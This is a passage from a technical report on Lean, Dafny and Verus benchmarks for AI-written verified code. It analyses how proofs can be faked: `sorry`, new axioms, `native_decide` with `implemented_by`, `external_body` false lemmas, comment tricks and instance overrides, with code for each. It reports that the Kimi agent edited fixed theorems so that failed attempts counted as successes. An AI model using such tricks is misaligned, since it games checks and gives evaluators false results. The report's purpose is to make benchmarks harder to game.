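The standard-library version establishes the least about the code, because Verus never checks its specifications of the list operations against what the operations actually do. Antoneac and colleagues acknowledge that such a proof cannot reveal a bug in the implementation. Counting `assume` statements would nevertheless rank this version level with the two complete proofs. A single trusted construct can also matter more than many small ones. In the fourth run, the model marked `link` as `external_body`, the function that connects neighbouring elements and so creates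 the structure of the list.

The researchers assigned the grades by reading six files themselves, all for one data structure, so the grades do not show that different people would grade a file the same way. Nor do the grades justify every assumption a model makes. The two complete proofs show that the array version needs no assumptions. In an earlier experiment on that version, Claude reduced its `assume` statements from 75 to 11 over four rounds. The last 11 remained because neither the model nor the existing lemmas could close one gap in the argument. Even so, Verus reported 45 functions verified and no errors.

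A benchmark could let models trust some code without proof, and still avoid grading each answer by hand, if the task file listed the external functions and their specifications, as many real projects already do, and the rules forbade the model from adding more. That works if the benchmark's designers know in advance which code Verus cannot handle. If the model has to decide which code to trust, banning additions rejects every honest answer for the library versions, while allowing `external_body` would also let a model skip the array version's proof.

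## VERINA, CLEVER and VeriBench: rules for Lean submissions

Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, so a Lean benchmark does not have to search a submission's text for trusted constructs. Yet VERINA, CLEVER and VeriBench, three Lean benchmarks from 2025 and 2026, state their rules almost entirely in terms of `sorry`, the placeholder for a missing proof. In all three, the model may also have to write the specification, which makes it harder to decide what counts as a success. VERINA mostly uses tests to check the model's specification, CLEVER requires a proof that it is right, and VeriBench uses a language model to grade it.

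### Word search and axiom reports

The following file claims that a program adds two numbers, although the program ignores the second one:

```lean
def myAdd (a b : Nat) : Nat := a

theorem helper (a b : Nat) : a = b := by
  sorry

theorem myAdd_correct (a b : Nat) : myAdd a b = a + b := by
  exact helper _ _

#print axioms myAdd_correct
-- 'myAdd_correct' depends on axioms: [sorryAx]
```

The main theorem is false, but its proof looks complete because it is a single call to `helper`, a lemma stating that any two natural numbers are equal. `helper` has `sorry` in place of a proof, and a checker that reads only the main theorem misses this. The `#print axioms` command also covers the lemmas a theorem depends on, so its output includes `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`.

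Searching the whole file would also find this `sorry`, but it would miss the problem if the model replaced the lemma with `axiom helper (a b : Nat) : a = b`. Lean would accept that file, and only the axiom report would reveal the change, by listing `helper`. Searching Lean's messages instead of the source avoids false alarms from comments, because Lean prints a warning for each declaration that contains `sorry` or its synonym `admit`. This search would also miss the new axiom, because Lean prints no such warning for it.

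Ordinary Lean proofs often rely on one or more of three standard axioms, `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`, so a checker cannot require an empty axiom report. SafeVerify, a checking tool listed on Reservoir, Lean's package index, allows only these three. It checks that the compiled submission implements the same theorems and definitions as the compiled task, in which theorems may still end in `sorry`. This catches a replaced theorem, which an axiom report would miss. SafeVerify also replays the submission's declarations to guard against code that tampers with Lean's record of what it has proved.

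Benchmarks need a separate rule for `native_decide`, which proves a claim by compiling and running it. A submission can make the compiled program differ from the definition that Lean reasons about. Suppose a constant `no` is defined as `false`, but the attribute `implemented_by` makes the compiler use another constant whose value is `true`. Then `native_decide` can prove `no = true`, while the kernel can prove `no = false`, and any theorem follows from the contradiction. The file contains neither `sorry` nor `axiom`, but Lean records the trust in the compiler as an extra axiom, so a checker that allows only the three standard axioms rejects the proof. That rule also rejects honest uses of `native_decide`, such as a calculation that would take the kernel too long.

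### VERINA: separate scores for code, specification and proof

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) built *VERINA* from 189 programming tasks in Lean. They translated 108 from two Dafny collections and adapted the other 81 from students' coursework. The coursework tasks were harder for the models. Each task has a description in ordinary language, a reference program, a reference specification and a set of tests. Positive tests are correct pairs of input and output, while negative tests contain either a forbidden input or a wrong output.

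A model can attempt three separate jobs. If it writes the program, VERINA runs the positive tests. If it writes the proof, it receives the reference program and specification, and Lean checks the result. Scoring a specification is more complicated, because two correct specifications can look quite different. VERINA therefore asks how the model's precondition P′ and postcondition Q′ relate to the reference conditions P and Q:

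| Requirement | Condition for every input x and output y |
|---|---|
| The precondition is sound | If P(x), then P′(x) |
| The precondition is complete | If P′(x), then P(x) |
| The postcondition is sound | If P(x) and Q′(x, y), then Q(x, y) |
| The postcondition is complete | If P(x) and Q(x, y), then Q′(x, y) |

A specification is sound if it admits no wrong program and complete if it admits every correct one. One VERINA task is to remove the element at position k from an array, with the precondition that k is less than the array's size. In an array of five elements, the last valid position is 4. If a model writes the precondition k < size − 1, a positive test with k = 4 shows that it is unsound, because it excludes a valid input. If the model writes k < size + 1, a negative test with k = 5 shows that the precondition is incomplete, because it accepts an invalid input.

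The evaluator first uses a language model to try to prove each condition. When that fails, as it usually does, the evaluator checks the condition on the test cases and, where Lean cannot decide a case directly, on generated values. If it finds no counterexample, it reports that the condition "might hold". A weak specification can therefore get full marks. For example, a model could put `s.size < 100 →` in front of a correct postcondition, which would then not constrain arrays of 100 or more elements, and tests on short arrays would not detect the change.

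This weakness does not affect the proof in VERINA's end-to-end task, where the model writes a specification and a program independently and then proves the program correct. Ye and colleagues require a proof against the reference specification, because a model could otherwise write a specification that repeats its program and prove the match in one line. In a related experiment, they gave models the reference program and asked for a specification. They read the answers and found no model that had copied the program.

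VERINA counts a proof as incorrect if it contains a placeholder such as `sorry`, and its prompt tells the model not to use "cheat codes like 'sorry'". The rule presumably also covers `admit`, another placeholder, but neither the rule nor the prompt names `axiom`, `native_decide`, `unsafe` or `extern`. The project's README, Reservoir's *Verina*, explains how to run the evaluation but doesn't describe the placeholder check, so it is unclear whether the harness searches for the word or has Lean list the axioms a proof depends on. The model only fills gaps in a fixed template, but the template for programs includes a gap for auxiliary definitions, where a model could put an axiom.

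In the original experiments, OpenAI's o3 did best among general-purpose models. With one attempt per task, it wrote a correct program for 72.6% of the tasks, a sound and complete specification for 52.3% and a valid proof for 4.9%. Goedel Prover V2, a model built for theorem proving, reached 11.2% on proofs. Letting models correct their proofs up to 64 times using Lean's error messages raised the best proof score to 20.1%. No model scored above 3.2% on the end-to-end task.

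Proof scores have since risen steeply. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested several systems on the proof task after excluding six tasks with errors in the program or the specification. Numina-Lean-Agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude Code, proved 159 of the remaining 183 (87%). Claude Code with a package of Lean instructions proved 136, and Aristotle, a prover from Harmonic, proved 132. The paper used its own version of the task files instead of VERINA's harness, and the provers did not see the natural-language descriptions.

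The highest claim comes from Carina Hong of Axiom, a company that develops AI for mathematics. Latent Space reports her figure of 187 out of 189 on VERINA's proof task, and notes that Axiom had not officially published benchmark numbers beyond its result on the Putnam mathematics competition. The figure is hard to reconcile with the six faulty tasks. If their theorems are false as written, a prover can solve at most 183 without exploiting a loophole. Axiom may have used a corrected version, since the VERINA team has repaired some of the errors, but at least four of the six would have to be provable in that version. The exact task files and a list of the axioms each of the 187 proofs depends on would settle whether the figure is valid.

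### CLEVER: proving two specifications equivalent

CLEVER requires a proof before accepting a specification, whereas VERINA may accept one because no test refutes it. For *CLEVER*, Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025) wrote Lean specifications for 161 of the 164 HumanEval problems, spending about 25 minutes on each and another 15 on review. They wanted to avoid specifications like one in FVAPPS, an earlier Lean benchmark whose specifications a language model had written. In that task, a program must find the smallest number of coins that wins every vote in an election. A program that always returns 0 satisfies all the theorems to prove, which include an upper bound, a few simple cases and a requirement that the answer not be negative.

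A CLEVER task has four steps:

1. The model reads the description and writes a specification without seeing the reference.
2. It receives the reference specification and proves that the two are equivalent.
3. It writes a program.
4. It proves that the program satisfies the reference specification.

The simplest task asks for the sum of two integers. Its reference specification requires `res - x - y = 0`, where `res` is the result. One model wrote `impl x y = x + y`, where `impl` stands for the program. It then had to prove this theorem:

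```lean
theorem spec_isomorphism :
  ∀ impl,
    (∀ x y, problem_spec impl x y) ↔
    (∀ x y, generated_spec impl x y)
```

This means that any program that satisfies one specification on all inputs also satisfies the other. A specification weaker than the reference makes the theorem false. For example, if the model's specification required only `impl x y ≥ x`, a program that returns x + 1 would satisfy it but violate the reference.

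The reference has to stay hidden during the first step, or the model could copy it and make the equivalence proof trivial. In the last step, the proof uses the reference rather than the model's own specification. Thakur and colleagues chose this to score programs independently of specifications, so a model that misunderstands the description in the first step can still earn credit for a verified program.

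They also worried that a model might copy a program out of the reference specification. If the specification of a palindrome test is a formula that Lean can compute, the model can paste that formula into the program, and the proof is nearly automatic. They therefore wrote the references as logical conditions that Lean cannot evaluate. This also limits honest uses of `native_decide`, which works only on claims that Lean can compute. It would not stop the `implemented_by` trick, which needs only room for two small definitions in the submission. The trick derives a contradiction from a computable claim, then uses the contradiction to prove everything else.

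According to Sosso and colleagues, CLEVER's harness rebuilds a Lean file from the sections that the model wrote, compiles it and checks that the keyword `sorry` is absent. The prompts for specifications and proofs also forbid only `sorry`. Rebuilding the file protects the theorem statements, but the rule against `sorry`, as described, doesn't cover new axioms or `native_decide`, and it would catch `admit` only if the harness searches Lean's warnings as well as the source.

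In the original test, a task counted as solved only if a model finished all four steps within 600 seconds. No approach solved more than one of the 161 tasks, and the one solved was adding two integers. Claude 3.7 with COPRA, a proof-search agent, verified 14 programs against their reference specifications, but no approach proved more than three generated specifications equivalent to the reference ones.

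### What an audit of CLEVER found

Sosso and colleagues reran CLEVER in 2026 with three agents that could use Lean as they worked: Claude Code with Opus 4.6, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with Kimi K2.5, an open model. Each agent had one attempt per step, limited to one hour, or four hours for Kimi.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs proved against the reference | 104 | 105 | 77 |
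| Of these, programs with a flawed reference | 34 | 33 | 24 |
| Tasks solved end to end | 55 | 56 | 35 |

Counting an extra run in which it wrote up to four specifications per task, Claude solved 59 of 161 tasks end to end. This is a real gain over the single task solved originally, but newer models, better tools and a longer time limit all contributed to it.

The audit's main finding was that 80 of the 161 reference specifications are arguably wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every case. In 15 tasks, the reference uses "and" where it needs "if". Suppose a function should return at least n whenever n is positive. The correct condition is "if n > 0, then result ≥ n". If the reference instead uses "n > 0 and result ≥ n", no program can satisfy it, because the condition is always false for n = 0. Two further tasks depend on open problems in mathematics. One asks for the nth prime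 Fibonacci number, and nobody knows whether there are infinitely many.

Other flaws make a reference too weak, so a proof can succeed without establishing the intended property. Just under a third of each agent's verified programs have a flawed reference. These passes are valid, because the agents followed the rules and proved what the benchmark required, but even a perfect checker for `sorry` and axioms would have left many of the successes in doubt. The agents noticed only about half of the flawed references while proving programs correct, whereas comparing two specifications exposed nearly all of them.

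The comparison has its own loophole. If no program can satisfy the reference on all inputs, the left side of the equivalence theorem is false for every `impl`. Any other impossible specification makes the right side false too, so the two sides are equivalent, and a model could pass by writing `False` as its specification. Claude proved two equivalences between impossible specifications, apparently without trying to cheat. Such proofs can raise the separate score for specifications, but they cannot produce an end-to-end success, because the last step requires a program that satisfies the impossible reference.

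CLEVER also rejects good answers, because in 13 tasks the description allows more than one reasonable reading and the agents chose a different reading from the reference's. When Sosso and colleagues counted any specification that fitted the description, Claude solved 151 of the 157 tasks whose fixed parts had no defects. That figure depends partly on judgment, because the agents decided which specifications were acceptable and the researchers inspected Claude's decisions. CLEVER's own criterion is more objective but understates what the agents can do.

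Kimi often edited parts of the file that it was not supposed to change. For example, it added an assumption to the theorem it had to prove or rewrote a fixed specification. Some of these edits turned failed attempts into reported successes. Sosso and colleagues then added a check to Kimi's runs that restores the original text, tells the model what it did wrong and lets it continue. The check also rejects new axioms. For all three agents, they also confirmed that `sorry` and `axiom` were absent from the answers that CLEVER's harness cannot score, such as proofs against a model's own specification. They do not mention `native_decide` among these checks, and they do not say how many of these edits Kimi made.

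Another 2026 result covers only CLEVER's last step, proving that a program is correct. Sosso and colleagues report that Goedel-Code-Prover, a system trained for this task, proved 54.0% of the correctness theorems. GPT-5.2 had written the programs, and Goedel-Code-Prover's developers had checked them by hand. In the same comparison, general-purpose reasoning models proved at most 23.6%. These figures aren't comparable to the end-to-end scores, because the systems didn't have to write a specification or a program.

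### VeriBench: a graded score

VeriBench gives the model a Python program instead of a description. The model must translate the program into Lean, add tests, decide which theorems express its correct behavior, and prove them. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) describes 884 such tasks, more than half of them about computer security. An AI model drafted a reference file for each task, and people reviewed it.

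A submission with gaps in its proofs can still earn points. Three factors between 0 and 1 measure the agent's work, and two more measure the reference file:

- whether the generated file compiles
- the share of its theorems proved without `sorry`
- how well its theorems cover those in the reference file
- whether the reference file passes its own tests
- whether the reference file's proofs are complete

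The full score is the geometric mean of all five factors, the fifth root of their product. Miranda and colleagues also report an agent-skill score, the cube root of the product of the first three. A single low factor reduces a geometric mean more than it reduces an ordinary average. For Codex with GPT-5.4, the three values are 1.000, 0.237 and 0.102, which have an ordinary average of 0.45 but a geometric mean of 0.29.

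Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's launch page, *VeriBench*, illustrates the score with two translations of a program that adds two numbers. Both state the theorem `myAdd a b = a + b`. One ends the proof in `sorry` and gets 0.26, and the other proves the theorem and gets 0.82. If that is the first file's only theorem, the printed formula would give it 0 rather than 0.26, because the second factor is 0 and the factors are multiplied. The calculation uses logarithms, and zero has none, so it presumably replaces zeros with a small positive number. If every other factor were 1, replacing the 0 with about 0.001 would give a score of roughly 0.25.

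| | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | Sonnet 4.6 as a baseline | Gemini 3 Flash preview | Leanstral v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiles | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.310 | 0.206 | 0.292 |
| Theorems without `sorry` | 0.237 | 0.114 | 0.282 | 0.043 | 0.065 |
| Coverage of the reference | 0.102 | 0.098 | 0.105 | 0.156 | 0.058 |
| Agent skill | 0.289 | 0.224 | 0.209 | 0.111 | 0.103 |

Codex and Claude Code produced files that always compiled, but most of their theorems ended in `sorry`, and the theorems covered little of the reference. Codex's score rises from 0.29 to 0.42 on the five-factor scale because that scale includes the quality of the reference files, about 0.72, which does not depend on the agent.

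The coverage figures are the least certain. A language model estimates them, and Miranda and colleagues compared its grades with those of five people. The correlation was 0.52, or 0.70 after they adjusted the grades to match the human scale and tested the adjustment on other tasks. The rank correlation was only about 0.32, so the model is a poor guide to which of two submissions is better. The reference files are also incomplete. According to the launch page, people checked that every reference theorem closes without `sorry`, but the same paragraph gives a "remaining sorry rate" of about 0.57. The paper uses the symbol for that rate to mean the share of proofs that are complete. Whether 0.57 is the unproved share or the proved share, a large part of the reference is unproved, and some of those theorems may be false. If one is, an agent that states only true theorems would lose coverage for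 leaving it out.

Of the three benchmarks, only VeriBench has materials that show `native_decide` in use. Its reference files use it to prove unit tests, for example that a binary search for 3 in the list from 1 to 5 returns position 2. The risk is small for such tests, since they concern single values and the general theorems have separate proofs. But a checker that allowed only the three standard axioms throughout the file would reject these reference files, so it would have to apply that rule only to the theorems.

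| Benchmark | `sorry` | `axiom` | `native_decide` |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Fails the proof | Not named in the rule | Not named in the rule |
| CLEVER | Fails the submission | Not named in the rule | Not named in the rule |
| VeriBench | Lowers the score | Not named in the rule | Appears in the reference files' tests |

### Partial credit or pass and fail

Miranda and colleagues defend partial credit by arguing that it distinguishes between systems that are still far from complete solutions. CLEVER's first results support this argument. Five of its six configurations solved one task end to end and the sixth solved none, so the headline score gave almost no indication of which was best. Most of the agents in the VeriBench table would probably also have scored near zero under a strict rule, which would have hidden the gap between compiling and proving.

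A user of verified software, however, needs the whole proof. A file whose only theorem ends in `sorry` establishes nothing about the program beyond what its tests show, yet a score of 0.26 could be read as about a quarter of a proof. The missing part is usually the difficult part, so the score does not measure how much work remains.

Another difficulty is that VeriBench seems to average each factor over all tasks before combining them, since each agent-skill figure in the table equals the cube root of the product of the three figures above it. An agent could therefore score well without finishing any task. For example, it might compile every file. On half of the tasks it might prove trivial theorems that cover nothing, and on the other half it might state exactly the right theorems and prove none. Its factors would be 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and its skill score would be 0.63, more than twice that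 of Codex.

Partial credit also lets a model raise its score by disguising each `sorry`. If the check looks only for `sorry`, replacing each one with an axiom would raise Codex's second factor from 0.237 to 1 and its skill score from 0.29 to 0.47, without any new proofs. An axiom report therefore matters at least as much here as under a pass-or-fail rule. VERINA avoids the averaging problem by reporting programs, specifications and proofs separately and adding a strict score for tasks in which everything succeeds. VeriBench could do the same by publishing the share of tasks with every theorem proved and the reference fully covered.

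### Who checks the scores

VERINA's README and VeriBench's launch page explain how to run the evaluations, but neither describes a public leaderboard or a procedure for submitting results. New scores therefore appear in research papers, interviews and company announcements. Logical Intelligence's company post *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art* (2026), for instance, names VERINA among the benchmarks the firm follows. Whoever reports a score has usually also chosen the version of the tasks and run the checks.

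| Benchmark and task | Best original result | Later result | Who checked the later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA, proof only | 20.1% | 159 of 183 | Sosso and colleagues, with their own task files |
| VERINA, proof only | 20.1% | 187 of 189 | Axiom's own claim |
| CLEVER, end to end | 1 of 161 | 59 of 161 | Sosso and colleagues, with CLEVER's harness |
| VeriBench, agent skill | 0.289 | None | – |

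Mathematical benchmarks in Lean show that outside checking is practical. PutnamBench, a collection of university competition problems, has used SafeVerify to check some of the solutions submitted to its official leaderboard. The leaderboard for AI formalization on Lean's own site accepts a solution only if it is correct and passes a set of "comparator tests". VERINA's proof task also provides a fixed theorem with a missing proof, so a tool like SafeVerify could check submissions with little change. The tool could compare CLEVER's equivalence and correctness theorems in the same way, once the team has repaired the references. It would be less useful for VeriBench, where the model chooses the theorems, so there is no fixed statement to compare.

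## The 2025 vericoding benchmark: filling gaps in a fixed template

CLEVER's harness assembles a Lean file from the sections a model writes, so the model cannot change the theorem it must prove. Bursuc and colleagues apply this method to specification-to-code tasks in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Their benchmark has 12,504 specifications, far more than VERINA or CLEVER.

The scores below date from September 2025, when Bursuc and colleagues released the paper. They published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026 under the same title, but with Ionel Emilian Chiosa as first author.

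### Where the specifications come from

Some of the specifications come from existing verification benchmarks: DafnyBench, VERINA, CLEVER and VerifiedCogen, a JetBrains collection of Rust programs with Verus specifications. Others began as ordinary programming problems in HumanEval and the larger APPS collection, or as the documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. Bursuc and colleagues also wrote BigNum, a set of 62 Dafny tasks on arithmetic with very large numbers, which cryptographic software needs. Language models then translated tasks from all these sources into whichever of the three languages each task lacked. FVAPPS, the largest source, exists only in Lean.

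| Language | Specifications | Used in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 3,029 | 2,334 |
| Verus | 2,334 | 2,166 |
| Lean | 7,141 | 6,368 |
| Total | 12,504 | 10,868 |

The other 1,636 did not compile or failed a formatting or quality check. More than half of the Lean tasks in the tests, 4,006 of them, come from FVAPPS. It includes an election task that a program can solve by always returning 0. Bursuc and colleagues report the FVAPPS results separately.

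To translate a task, a model rewrites the specification and the definitions it uses, then tries again if the verifier reports errors. A second model compares the translation with the original, looking for shortcuts such as `ensures true` in place of a real postcondition. Some errors remain. In one Dafny task, the precondition describes the format of an input text using functions without bodies, including one that splits the text into lines. The Verus translation invents bodies for these functions. Its line splitter returns a single line containing the word "dummy" for every input, and the translated precondition is always true.

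### From the model's text to a verdict

One Dafny task asks for a method that adds two binary numbers. In outline, and with different variable names, the file looks like this:

```dafny
// fixed: definitions
predicate valid_bitstr(v: seq<int>) { ... }
ghost function str2int(v: seq<int>): int { ... }

// gap 1: helper functions and lemmas

// fixed: specification
method add(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>) returns (sum: seq<int>)
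  requires valid_bitstr(a) && valid_bitstr(b)
  ensures valid_bitstr(sum)
  ensures str2int(sum) == str2int(a) + str2int(b)

// gap 2: the method body
{
  assume false;
}
```

`valid_bitstr` checks that every element is 0 or 1, and `str2int` converts the sequence to a number, lowest digit first. The `assume false` is a placeholder that lets the unfinished file verify. The model sees the whole file, but the prompt asks for nothing except a list with one piece of text per gap. The harness then works as follows:

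1. It inserts the model's texts into its own copy of the file, where they replace whatever was in the gaps.
2. A checker searches the inserted texts for known ways of bypassing the verifier.
3. The verifier runs on the complete file.
4. If both steps succeed, the task counts as solved. Otherwise the model receives the error messages from both, together with the original file and its failed version, and tries again.

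Each model had five attempts per task, or ten on BigNum. Every attempt after the first was a repair of the previous one, so a model that chose a bad approach never got a completely fresh start.

This design closes the main loopholes in DafnyBench's success conditions. The model returns only the text for two gaps in the template, so it cannot delete an `ensures` line. It also cannot redefine `valid_bitstr` as `false`, the trick that worked with `sorted` in DafnyBench's binary search, because the definition is in the fixed part and Dafny rejects a second definition with the same name.

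The checker also examines only the text the model adds, so an assumption the task's author left in the fixed part doesn't count against the model. DafnyBench's text search could not handle such files well.

### What a model can still put in the gaps

Models need the helper gap to write legitimate solutions. One Lean task concerns a variant of the Fibonacci sequence in which each number is the sum of the previous four. The specification describes the sequence as a relation that Lean cannot compute, so GPT-5 had no formula to copy. It wrote a helper function that returns four consecutive numbers of the sequence and a lemma proving by induction that all four are correct. Its solution calls the function and returns the first of the four.

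The same gap accepts a false lemma. The following text would make Verus accept a wrong answer to its version of the binary-number task:

```rust
// gap 1
#[verifier::external_body]
proof fn anything()
    ensures false,
{ }

// gap 2
{
    proof { anything(); }
    Vec::new()
}
```

Verus treats `anything` as an axiom. Calling it produces a contradiction, so Verus accepts an empty list as the sum of any two numbers. This answer leaves the specification unchanged, so only the search for bypasses can catch it.

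A template doesn't fully protect the specification either. In the Dafny tasks, the text for the second gap includes the opening brace of the method body, and Dafny allows further conditions before that brace. A model could therefore return `requires false { sum := []; }`. The harness would paste this after the last `ensures` line, giving the method an impossible precondition that makes its proof vacuous. A checker could prevent this by requiring the text to begin with a brace, or by comparing the parsed specification with the original after insertion.

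Lean allows a less obvious change. The meaning of `+` depends on declarations called instances, and Lean normally uses the most recent one that fits. In the Lean version of the task, a model could put this line in the helper gap:

```lean
instance : HAdd Nat Nat Nat := ⟨fun _ _ => 0⟩
```

From then on, the sum of any two natural numbers is 0. The theorem still reads `str2int (add v1 v2) = str2int v1 + str2int v2`, but it now requires the result to represent 0, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An axiom report would show nothing unusual. SafeVerify should detect the change because it compares the compiled theorem, rather than its source text, with the original.

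Bursuc and colleagues do not discuss these particular edits or report seeing them in a model's answer.

### The four kinds of cheating on the authors' list

Bursuc and colleagues describe four ways a model might get past the verifier. The most direct is to switch it off with `assume(false)` or `sorry`, and they note that one can instruct the verifier to reject such proofs. Another is to replace a postcondition with `ensures true`, which the template is meant to prevent.

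The third is to copy the program out of the specification. A Dafny task derived from APPS asks for the number of multiples of x between a and b. Its specification requires `count == CountDivisibleInRange(a, b, x)`, and the fixed part of the file defines that function with an explicit formula. Dafny compiles ordinary functions, so a model can solve the task in one line:

```dafny
count := CountDivisibleInRange(a, b, x);
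```

The program is correct and the proof is complete, but whoever wrote the specification supplied most of the solution. In the binary-number task, `str2int` is a ghost function, so executable code cannot call it. This only partly prevents copying, since a model can usually rewrite the formula under a new name. Bursuc and colleagues expect models to use whatever they can from a specification, and they place the responsibility on the people who write specifications. It is hard to call this cheating when the model has only the specification to work from.

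The last method uses comments. A model ends its text for the first gap with the symbol that opens a comment and begins its text for the second gap with the symbol that closes it:

```dafny
/*   end of the text for gap 1
method add(...) returns (...)
  requires ...
  ensures ...
start of the text for gap 2   */
method add(a: seq<int>, b: seq<int>) returns (sum: seq<int>)
{
  sum := [];
}
```

The fixed specification is now inside a comment. Dafny ignores it and verifies the second `add`, which places no condition on its result. A text search would still find every line of the specification in the file, and neither gap contains a trusted construct. Bursuc and colleagues expected models to try this but did not see it happen. A checker can guard against it by rejecting any text with an unclosed comment. It can't ban all comments, because the repair prompts for Dafny and Verus include an instruction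 to mark each changed helper with one.

### What the prompts forbid and what the checker tests

The prompts name several trusted constructs that a model must avoid, but the lists differ between languages.

| Language | Named in the prompt | Examples not named |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | `assume`, `{:axiom}` | `{:verify false}`, `{:extern}`, `expect`, lemmas without a body |
| Verus | `assume`, `unimplemented!()` | `admit()`, `external_body` |
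| Lean | `sorry`, `admit`, `axiom`, `unsafe`, `Unchecked.cast`, `@[extern]` | `native_decide`, `implemented_by` |

The prompts for Dafny and Verus add a general ban on other verification shortcuts, so a model that used `external_body` would disobey its instructions. `unimplemented!()` is a Rust placeholder that stops the program if execution reaches it. Verus programmers often use it as the body of an `external_body` function, so a ban on it would catch some of these functions, but not the `anything` lemma above, whose body is empty.

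The Lean prompt lets the model use `sorry` in its early attempts to get useful error messages, as long as none remains at the end. A `sorry` in a rejected answer is therefore not evidence that the model tried to cheat.

The checker determines whether a forbidden construct causes a failure. Bursuc and colleagues say its tests differ by language and cover known bypasses as well as tricks they noticed during the experiments. They mention `assume(false)` and `sorry` but do not print the full list of patterns. Readers therefore can't tell from the prompt whether an `external_body` lemma would have passed. The evaluation scripts are in the project's repository, but Bursuc and colleagues warn in the README that some may not run because they were cut down to keep the paper anonymous during review.

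A stricter check for Lean would require changing the tasks. The quality table lists 49 cases among the 62 BigNum tasks in which a definition in the fixed part contains `sorry`. Any theorem that refers to such a definition depends on `sorryAx`, even if the model's proof uses no loopholes, so a rule based on Lean's axiom report would reject it.

Developers can also test a checker by giving it answers it should reject. A forum post, *SPARK is now in the vericoding benchmark*, describes an outside contributor's proposal to add 26 tasks in SPARK, a verifiable subset of the Ada language. The contributor submitted wrong programs, unproved assumptions and code with verification switched off to make sure the harness rejected them. The harness also fails any answer for which the verifier reports no checks, a mistake the contributor admits to having made once.

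### Scores by language

The headline results are union scores over nine models.

| Tasks | Number | Best single model | Union of nine models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | Claude Opus 4.1: 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | GPT-5: 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean, without FVAPPS | 2,361 | GPT-5: 17.9% | 26.8% |
| Lean, FVAPPS only | 4,006 | GPT-5: 38.0% | 41.8% |

*AlgoVeri* (2026), for example, cites this benchmark's success rates as over 80% for Dafny and 40% for Verus, but these are union rates that no single model achieved. As on DafnyBench, the union is also more likely to include undetected bypasses, because most tasks received up to 45 answers (nine models with five attempts each).

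Bursuc and colleagues separated FVAPPS from the other Lean tasks because its weaker specifications allow more trivial solutions. GPT-5's score is more than twice as high on FVAPPS as on the other tasks, which fits that explanation. Combining the two groups would raise the Lean union score from 26.8% to about 36%.

FVAPPS comes with unit tests that could expose trivial programs. According to the paper's results section, Bursuc and colleagues did not apply the tests in these experiments, but according to an appendix, they did. The newsletter *can we secure ai with formal methods* urges anyone who runs FVAPPS to include the tests, which it calls just about the hardest part of the benchmark. If the 38.0% was obtained without them, it is weak evidence of how many of the programs do what their descriptions require.

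The published Dafny total of 82.2% also doesn't quite match its parts. Weighting the union score for each source by its number of tasks gives 80.4%, a difference of about 40 tasks. The same calculation reproduces the published totals for Verus and Lean. The results file also appears to be missing some combinations of model and task. It contains 55,397 outcomes, but nine models on the 6,861 tasks outside FVAPPS should have produced 61,749.

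Other defects make the scores too low. The quality check found a problem with ghost types in 150 of the 440 Verus tasks taken from DafnyBench. A specification may be impossible to satisfy if it requires a ghost type where running code needs an ordinary machine integer. The union score on the DafnyBench group is 34.8%, compared with 55.8% on one of the NumPy groups, where only 5 of 581 tasks have the problem.

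Many tasks are also close variants of each other. BigNum's 62 tasks cover only 13 functions, with different helper functions supplied each time, and 42% of the Dafny tasks taken from DafnyBench count as near-duplicates. A model that can solve one problem will therefore often get credit several times.

### Reading a sample of the successes

Bursuc and colleagues read a sample of the accepted answers, which most of the earlier papers did not do. They picked five successes at random for each language and source, or about 120 in total, with eight sources per language. They found no cheating beyond what the checker had already caught.

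They found that roughly 9% of the specifications behind these successes were too weak, and that another 15% were poor translations. In Dafny, the models gave trivial solutions when the specification allowed them. Many Verus specifications were weak because of translation errors, for instance in BigNum, where the Verus version differed from the original Dafny. Some of the weakness in the Lean specifications came from the original benchmarks.

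In about a quarter of the sampled successes, the model therefore proved something other than what the task was meant to require. These are not invalid passes under this report's definition, because each program satisfies the specification the model received. Bursuc and colleagues likewise describe the tasks as valid but different from the intended ones.

These percentages are less reliable for the whole benchmark than for the sample, because each source contributed five answers per language regardless of its size. A NumPy group with 58 Dafny tasks therefore counts as much as APPS with 677. The sample is also too small to rule out occasional invalid passes. The paper does not report how many answers the checker rejected, a figure that would have shown how often the models tried a bypass.

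### LC0033: an empty list that counts as sorted

Task LC0033, which comes from CLEVER, shows how a weak specification produces a worthless success. The intended program takes a list of integers, removes duplicates and sorts the rest. The specification requires the following of the result for an input list `l`:

```lean
(∀ x, x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l ∧ result.count x = 1) ∧
List.Sorted Int.le result
```

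The specification requires that the result be in order and that a number be in the result exactly when it is in the input and occurs once in the result. One model wrote code that returns the empty list for every input, and Lean accepted the proof.

For the input [5, 3, 5], the right answer is [3, 5], but an empty result also satisfies the first condition. The left side of that condition is false for every x, because nothing is in an empty list. For x = 5, the number is in the input, but the right side also requires it to occur once in the result, where it doesn't occur at all. Both sides are therefore false, so the condition holds. The same reasoning applies to every other number, and an empty list is trivially sorted.

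The right side mistakenly refers to the result. If the program leaves a number out, its count falls to 0 and both sides become false, so the specification never rejects an omission. Any sorted selection of the input's distinct numbers passes, which for [5, 3, 5] means [], [3], [5] and [3, 5].

Separating the two requirements repairs the specification:

```lean
(∀ x, x ∈ result ↔ x ∈ l) ∧
(∀ x ∈ result, result.count x = 1) ∧
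List.Sorted Int.le result
```

Now 5 is in the input and must therefore be in the result, so an empty list fails.

Bursuc and colleagues present this answer as a model exploiting an incomplete specification, but it breaks no rule. Models in the main experiment received no plain-language description of the task, so the specification was their only statement of what the program should do. In a separate experiment on VERINA's tasks, adding descriptions did not improve success rates by a statistically significant amount. Bursuc and colleagues did not report whether the descriptions reduced the number of trivial solutions, which success rates don't measure.

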